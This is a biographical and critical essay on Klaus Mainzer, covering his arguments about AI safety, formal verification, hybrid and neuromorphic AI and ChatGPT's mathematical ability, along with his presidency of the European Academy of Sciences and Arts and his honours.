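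His second point was that people should decide what AI is for, which he called *Technikgestaltung*, or technology design. He argued that social, ecological, legal and ethical aims should shape a technology from the start, and that AI has to prove itself as a service in society. That standard is weak on its own, since a surveillance system serves the government that runs it. In the 2025 chapter he was more specific and tied this service to human dignity and autonomy as democratic constitutions protect them.

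The second edition (2019) added chapters on the safety of AI and on responsibility. The third, Mainzer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, was listed in August 2026 with a noticeably different description. According to that description, AI is no longer only "statistical data optimisation" but is beginning to explain and decide, imitate the brain's energy efficiency and combine with quantum computing. TUM's chapter list for the new edition splits the old chapter on infrastructure into one on cars and one on factories. The list has no separate entries for the two chapters added in 2019, though their material may have moved elsewhere.

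### Black boxes, tests and proofs

A neural network consists of simple units in layers, with a number, or weight, on each connection. In training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the output with the desired one, traces the error back through the layers and adjusts the weights. Mainzer compared large networks to the systems that statistical physics studies. Researchers can describe the overall trend, but may be unable to find the cause of a single decision because there are so many weights. He argued that because responsibility depends on causes, this is a legal and moral problem as well as a technical one.

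Large networks are still opaque in late 2026, but responsibility is easier to assign than Mainzer suggested. German law makes the keeper of a car liable for most accidents whether or not anyone can show a fault, so a victim can receive compensation even if no one can explain what the network did. An explanation matters more for deciding who was to blame and for preventing further accidents.

Mainzer wanted more than tests for safety-critical systems, because a test reveals only the errors someone happens to find. Statistics support his view, since a tester who sees nothing go wrong in n miles can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 3/n per mile. Showing that a self-driving car causes no more than one death per 100 million miles would therefore take about 300 million miles without a death, and the tester would have to start again after a major change to the software.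 Mainzer's alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program does what its specification requires, which could then be a basis for certifying it.

Engineers train a network to recognize pedestrians because nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like, and without that specification they cannot prove that the network recognizes pedestrians correctly. They can prove narrower properties, for instance that small changes to an image will not change the network's answer, or verify the conventional software around the network, such as the code that controls an emergency brake.

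Verification connects this work to the constructive mathematics of his youth. With Peter Schuster and Helmut Schwichtenberg he edited two volumes called *Proof and Computation* (2018 and 2022), which cover, among other subjects, program extraction, a method of obtaining a program from a constructive proof. Euclid's theorem that there is always a larger prime provides a simple example. For any whole number n, the product of all the numbers from 1 to n, plus 1, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any number from 2 to n. Its smallest divisor above 1 is a prime, which must therefore be larger than n. The proof also shows how to compute such a prime. For n = 5, the product plus 1 is 121, whose smallest divisor above 1 is 11. A program extracted in this way is correct because the proof is correct, but the weights of a trained network come from data and have no such proof.

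### Hybrid AI and brain-like hardware

Mainzer has used "hybrid AI" in two senses. In *Grenzen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2022), written with the Tübingen logician Reinhard Kahle and published in English as *Limits of AI*, the term means combining rules with statistics. Early AI derived answers by logic from rules supplied by experts. A medical expert system could show how it reached a diagnosis, but it lacked the experience and intuition that doctors cannot put into rules. Statistical learning picks up such skills from examples but doesn't show how it reaches its results, so a hybrid would use each method where the other is weak.

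The computer scientist Richard Sutton took the opposite view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that in chess, Go and speech recognition, general methods that exploit growing computing power had eventually beaten systems with built-in human knowledge. The success of language models since then has mostly supported his view.

In Mainzer's later books, including *Artificial Intelligence of Neuromorphic Systems* (2025), hybrid AI also means combining digital computers with quantum computers and neuromorphic hardware (chips modeled on the brain). *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and Emerging Technologies* (2026), the first volume of a new series, extends the case to generative AI such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. He argued similarly about energy policy in a 2023 book, warning Europe against relying on a single technology and recommending a portfolio of technologies instead.

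He gives two main reasons for brain-like hardware, and the better one is energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A conventional computer keeps its memory apart from its processor, and moving data between them uses much of the power. A memristor, a component that Leon Chua predicted in 1971, has a resistance that depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can store a weight and calculate with it in the same place. If voltages V₁, V₂, … reach a wire through memristors with conductances G₁, G₂, …, the current in the wire is

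I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …

This is the weighted sum that an artificial neuron needs, and the circuit produces it without fetching any weight from a separate memory.

The other reason is that analogue machines could in theory compute things that no digital computer can. Mainzer based this on a series of theorems about neural networks. Simple networks with whole-number weights can do only what a machine with a small fixed memory can. Networks that feed their output back in can match any digital computer if their weights are fractions, and can do more if their weights are arbitrary real numbers.

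The last result is correct but of little practical use. A weight that is a real number has infinitely many digits, which could encode the answers to a problem that no computer can solve, and the network reads them off. Nobody could set such a weight or protect it from noise. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even a tiny amount of noise reduces analogue networks to the power of the weakest class, the machines with a fixed memory.

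Quantum computers do not exceed the limits of Turing computability either, since a digital computer can simulate them, though far more slowly. TUM's summary of the 2025 book wrongly places quantum computing "beyond the limits of digital Turing computability". Mainzer was more careful in his chapter of the same year, where he described their advantage as speed.

### Can statistical learning do mathematics?

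Mainzer's most testable claims about AI concern ChatGPT. In the 2025 chapter he called it a stochastic machine that recombines patterns from its training texts. He granted that it does this astonishingly well, and added that it shows how much of journalism and cultural life is also recombination. But he wrote that it cannot do the simplest mathematics at all. According to him, it could repeat the definition of a prime number but not decide whether a given number is prime, and it could not really write computer programs, only imitate stored fragments by guessing.

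The first ChatGPT often got sums wrong, so "unreliable" would have been a fair description of it. "Not at all" was too strong even then, and the claim is plainly false in late 2026, when AI systems find major proofs that computers then check. In 2024, before the chapter came out, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had already solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

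A defender of Mainzer could reply that such a system has learned from more than patterns in text, since developers also train models on problems with checkable answers and let them run programs and correct their mistakes. That is true, and it supports the narrow claim that imitating text is not enough for dependable reasoning. But these models are still neural networks whose weights come from training, so the reply doesn't support the broader claim that systems built on statistical learning lack logical reasoning.

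His recommendation in the same chapter, to combine machine learning with proof assistants (programs like Lean), has held up much better than his diagnosis. AlphaProof combines them this way, with a trained network that proposes the steps of a proof and a rule-based program that checks them. This is hybrid AI in the sense of the 2022 book, although the network's share of the work also fits Sutton's view.

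However, Lean verifies the proof, not the network that produced it. Mathematicians can trust a verified proof without knowing how the network found it, as long as the formal statement matches the original problem. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a similar network has no such checker, so Mainzer's demand for explanations and safeguards applies there as strongly as it did in 2019.

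## What has he done in the academies, and what do his honours show?

Mainzer is president of the European Academy of Sciences and Arts (EASA), a private learned society. It is not a body of the European Union and is unrelated to the EU aviation agency with the same initials. Most of his later honours date from his presidency, and several came from the academy's partners.

### The academy and its members

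In his inaugural speech, *Challenges for Europe*, Mainzer (2022) named three founders of the academy: Franz König, a cardinal who had kept up contacts across the Iron Curtain; Nikolaus Lobkowicz, a political philosopher and former president of the University of Munich; and Felix Unger, a heart surgeon in Salzburg who ran the academy until 2020. They founded it in 1990, as the Eastern Bloc was dissolving, and its statutes still contain the phrase "spiritual unity of Europe".

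The European Academy of Sciences and Arts has about 2,000 members in seven classes, which include medicine, the arts and world religions as well as the sciences. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a member must nominate each candidate, the dean of the class and a member of the nomination committee assess the candidate, and the senate decides. The report also lists 37 Nobel laureates, several of whom have died, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Peter Higgs.

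The organisation behind these names is small, with two people managing the office. The province of Salzburg has supported the academy since 1990, according to a birthday volume for Unger from the European Academy of Sciences and Arts, and sponsors pay for some events. About 250 members, or roughly one in eight, came to the annual plenary in March 2026, according to the academy's *Festive Plenary Days 2026* (2026).

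The Salzburg academy, of which Mainzer is president, has "Academia Europaea" among its registered short names. That is also the name of a separate academy in London, founded in 1988, of which he is a member. A biography that mentions only "Academia Europaea" could therefore be referring to either.

### Two votes for a second term

Mainzer took office on 24 November 2020 after a written vote of all members. *EASA President and Vice-Presidents* (2020), a notice from the European Academy of Sciences and Arts, gives his term as 2020–2024, but the term ran for at least five years. The next term, for which he could be re-elected, was due to start on 24 November 2025.

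The general assembly re-elected Mainzer on 7 March 2025, according to the European Academy of Sciences and Arts' *Election of a new Presidium* (2025), and TUM also reported a second term. On 10 December 2025, however, the academy's arbitration court demanded a repeat of the election by the next general assembly at the latest. The old presidium chose an online vote on 26 February 2026, and the members approved that method by a large majority. The annual report's short note on the ruling does not explain what was wrong with the first election.

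Mainzer evidently won the repeat. An extract from Austria's register of associations, the Vereinsregister (2026), lists his term as 26 February 2026 to 25 February 2031, with the same three vice-presidents as in 2025. The register is based partly on information from the associations themselves, and by its own disclaimer the extract does not certify that anyone validly holds office. The extract is still better evidence for his current term than the March 2025 announcement, which reported a vote that the academy had to repeat.

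### "We are a working academy!"

The pandemic delayed Mainzer's inaugural speech until 2022. In it he said he wanted a "working academy" rather than an assembly of deserving and mostly older members. The senate had already set up three expert groups: one on digitalisation and AI, one on environment, climate and energy, and one on research, innovation and education. Each was to write a position paper, and all three papers came out in December 2022. Mainzer coordinated the one on AI.

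His speech connected the first two subjects by arguing that computing uses so much electricity that digitalisation should begin with cleaner energy. The energy group favoured hydrogen as a bridging technology and also looked at nuclear fission and fusion. As he would again in his 2023 book on energy policy, Mainzer recommended an energy portfolio, which he compared to a portfolio of shares, and he cited Europe's dependence on Russian gas as a warning. The comparison is sound up to a point, but a portfolio offers protection only if its parts don't all fail together. Hydrogen stores and moves energy, so it adds little security if producers make it from the same gas that the portfolio was meant to replace.

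The papers' effects outside the academy are hard to find. Mainzer wrote that they led to invitations from institutions such as the European University Institute in Florence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. One of the academy's stated aims is to advise European institutions, but he names no law or policy that the papers changed in his prefaces to the last two annual reports. In the European Academy of Sciences and Arts' *Annual Report 2024* (2025), he also said that the academy had contributed to guidelines on generative AI in *Nature*. He probably meant an October 2023 article whose first author, the psychologist Claudi Bockting, is a member of the academy. He and Bockting helped organise a meeting on the same subject in Paris in May 2024.

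The academy also started a journal, *Proceedings of the European Academy of Sciences and Arts* (PEASA), in 2022. It normally sends papers to two reviewers, and a directory of open-access journals began listing it in 2025. But it is small and not very selective. In 2025 it received 15 papers and published 16, some presumably submitted the year before. Its editor-in-chief, the archaeologist Ioannis Liritzis, wrote or co-wrote four of the 16. Downloads fell from 13,136 in 2024 to 11,071 in 2025.

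Much of the academy's other work is conferences and agreements. In October 2024 it joined the World Academy of Art and Science and Alma Mater Europaea in a "Global Peace Offensive" to encourage governments to set up peace ministries. The three founded a centre for it in Maribor, Slovenia, in September 2025. The academy also holds the yearly Danube conferences with national academies along the river and awards a tolerance prize.

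The best outside evidence for the "working academy" is that the Beijing-based Alliance of International Science Organizations agreed to fund a conference project on AI and complex systems, with applications to water, food and health. Mainzer says the application went through international peer review, which would mean that people outside the academy judged it. Other projects have had less success. A 700-page handbook of tolerance is planned for 2028, but its editors complained in the 2024 report that the academy had not been able to provide even a small share of the funding.

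### Human rights and China

The other theme of the inaugural speech was human rights. Mainzer said Europe needed to stay innovative and offer an attractive model of democracy, with separation of powers and respect for international law. The general assembly decided that members should take an oath to stand up for human rights.

His example of the opposite was China. He said that the country's "Social Score" programme creates a digital twin of every citizen that records all their data, statements and behaviour, and that machine learning can already infer people's intentions from it, which he called "almost mind reading". Surveillance in China is extensive, but he misdescribed the social credit system. The national system consists mainly of blacklists and records of whether companies and individuals obey regulations and court orders. Some cities have tried scoring their residents, but there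 is no single score for every citizen.

Since then, China has become one of the academy's main partners. Mainzer lectured at Tongji University and Peking University in November 2024 and toured several more universities in October 2025. The academy also agreed to cooperate with a new neuroscience centre at Shanghai International Studies University, which will fund stays of two or three months for up to ten academy members a year.

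None of this contradicts the speech. Scientists have good reasons to keep talking across political divides, as the academy's founders did in the Cold War. But an oath to defend human rights matters most when defending them is awkward. The academy's accounts of his two trips mention disaster resilience, energy-saving computers and AI in education, but not surveillance.

### AI standards and acatech

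Mainzer was also on the steering group for Germany's roadmap on AI standards, presented at a government summit on 30 November 2020, six days after he became president. The German standards bodies DIN and DKE led the work, and about 300 experts took part. They asked for a basic security standard covering all AI systems, common ways of describing data so that systems can work together, and a national programme for testing and certifying AI.

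They also proposed a quick first check of how much harm a system could do. A program that recommends films would then need little further testing, while one that controls a car would need a great deal. The EU's AI Act of 2024 similarly imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. The roadmap fits Mainzer's idea of technology design, but it had so many contributors that nobody can say which parts are his.

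At acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, he organised and chaired a conference in October 2024 on responsibility in the development and use of AI. IBM hosted it in Berlin, and the audience included people who build AI systems. The conference was closer to his own research than most of what he does in Salzburg.

### Honours since 2022

| Date | Honour | Connection with the academy |
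|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Meckatzer Philosophy Prize | None apparent |
| 2023 | Gold medal of INTERCEDU, an education centre in Bratislava | "A sponsor and an honorary senator" set up the centre |
| March 2024 | Honorary doctorate, Alma Mater Europaea, Maribor | Close partner; its founder is the academy's delegate for Slovenia |
| December 2024 | Dimitrie Cantemir medal, Academy of Sciences of Moldova | Partner; its president is a member |
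| December 2024 | UNESCO medal | He received it at the Moldovan academy |
| April 2025 | Honorary doctorate, Dimitrie Cantemir Christian University, Bucharest | None apparent before the award |
| October 2025 | Honorary professorships, Soochow University and a university in Xi'an | Given during his lecture tour |
| April 2026 | Honorary membership, Academy of Sciences of Moldova | Partner, as above |

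He also has a gold medal from the foundation of the Slovak businessman Štefan Kassay, whose date is uncertain.

He received the Meckatzer prize for his life's work in philosophy, and it is the honour most clearly about his ideas. It is probably named after the Meckatzer brewery in the Allgäu, in southern Germany. Alma Mater Europaea's brochure misspells the name as "Merkatzer".

The Maribor doctorate is a much less independent honour. Alma Mater Europaea, which awarded it, is legally separate from the academy but describes itself as working in line with the academy's mission. It honoured Mainzer partly for his academic and organisational contributions to its own development. All three people who gave speeches praising him were academy members, including Unger, its honorary president. Slovenia's quality agency accredited the institution as a university on 21 March 2024, within two weeks of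 the ceremony. That October, Mainzer called the university a model for other countries in a speech at the inauguration of its rector, Ludvik Toplak, who had presented him with the doctorate.

The Moldovan academy's Cantemir medal is its highest distinction. It gave the same medal in May 2024 to the composer Violeta Dinescu, then the Salzburg academy's dean of arts, so two of that academy's senior officers received it within eight months. (The Bucharest university is a different institution, named after the same Moldavian prince and scholar.)

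The honorary membership is better documented, because the Academy of Sciences of Moldova's *Cu privire la alegerea membrilor de onoare* (2026) gives reasons for all seven people elected on 23 April 2026. One of them, the cell biologist James Rothman, is a Nobel laureate, but all seven citations also mention some tie to Moldova or its academy, such as summer schools, joint projects or support for Moldovan researchers. Mainzer's citation mentions his close cooperation and public lectures there. The membership therefore recognises these ties as well as his work.

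The citation also praises *Thinking in Complexity* and then mistakenly lists its subtitle, *The Computational Dynamics of Matter, Mind, and Mankind*, as a separate book. The Salzburg academy was similarly careless about his honours in its 2025 report, which gives three different names for the university in Xi'an that made him an honorary professor and places it in Shanghai.

For fellowships such as the Heisenberg, which Mainzer won in 1980, reviewers compare applicants' research and turn many of them down. Nobody applies for an honorary doctorate, and a university usually gives one to someone it already knows, which is normal and doesn't make the honour undeserved. Colleagues arguably made Mainzer president because of his earlier career, but the honours since 2023 are mainly evidence of his standing as an organiser and ambassador for European science. They provide little evidence of whether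 his arguments on complexity or AI are right. Reviews and criticism by specialists are much better evidence of that.

### The lecture in Moldova

The Moldovan academy planned to present Mainzer with his insignia on 12 June 2026, at a meeting for its 65th anniversary. In April, the European Academy of Sciences and Arts' *EASA President Klaus Mainzer elected as Honorary Member* (2026) announced that his keynote would cover AI and the future of knowledge, including opportunities and risks for education and science. By June, the subject had changed to the current state of AI and its challenges for Europe, according to the programme in the European Academy's *Festive Meeting dedicated to the 65th Anniversary* (2026).

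He probably did go. According to a headline that month on the website of the Academy of Sciences of Moldova, he planted magnolias at the national botanical garden with the Nobel laureate Randy Schekman and the chemist Marius Andruh.

On an earlier visit to Moldova, Mainzer said that in the age of AI the size of a country matters less than the creativity of its people. Tofan (2024) used the remark in the title of *Prof. Klaus Mainzer*, an interview for the Moldovan academy. A few weeks later, Mainzer made a similar point about DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, whose developers had competed with American companies at lower cost.

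DeepSeek is an awkward example for a country of fewer than three million people. Its developers were inventive, but they also had about 2,000 advanced chips for training a single model and could recruit from one of the world's largest pools of engineers. Mainzer's remark is more convincing about using AI than about building it. A small country can adapt models that others have released, for instance to Romanian-language schools or to its own farms and hospitals, because skilled people matter more than size for that work. The country would still depend on foreign companies for the most capable systems, the kind of one-sided dependence he warned Europe about in 2022.
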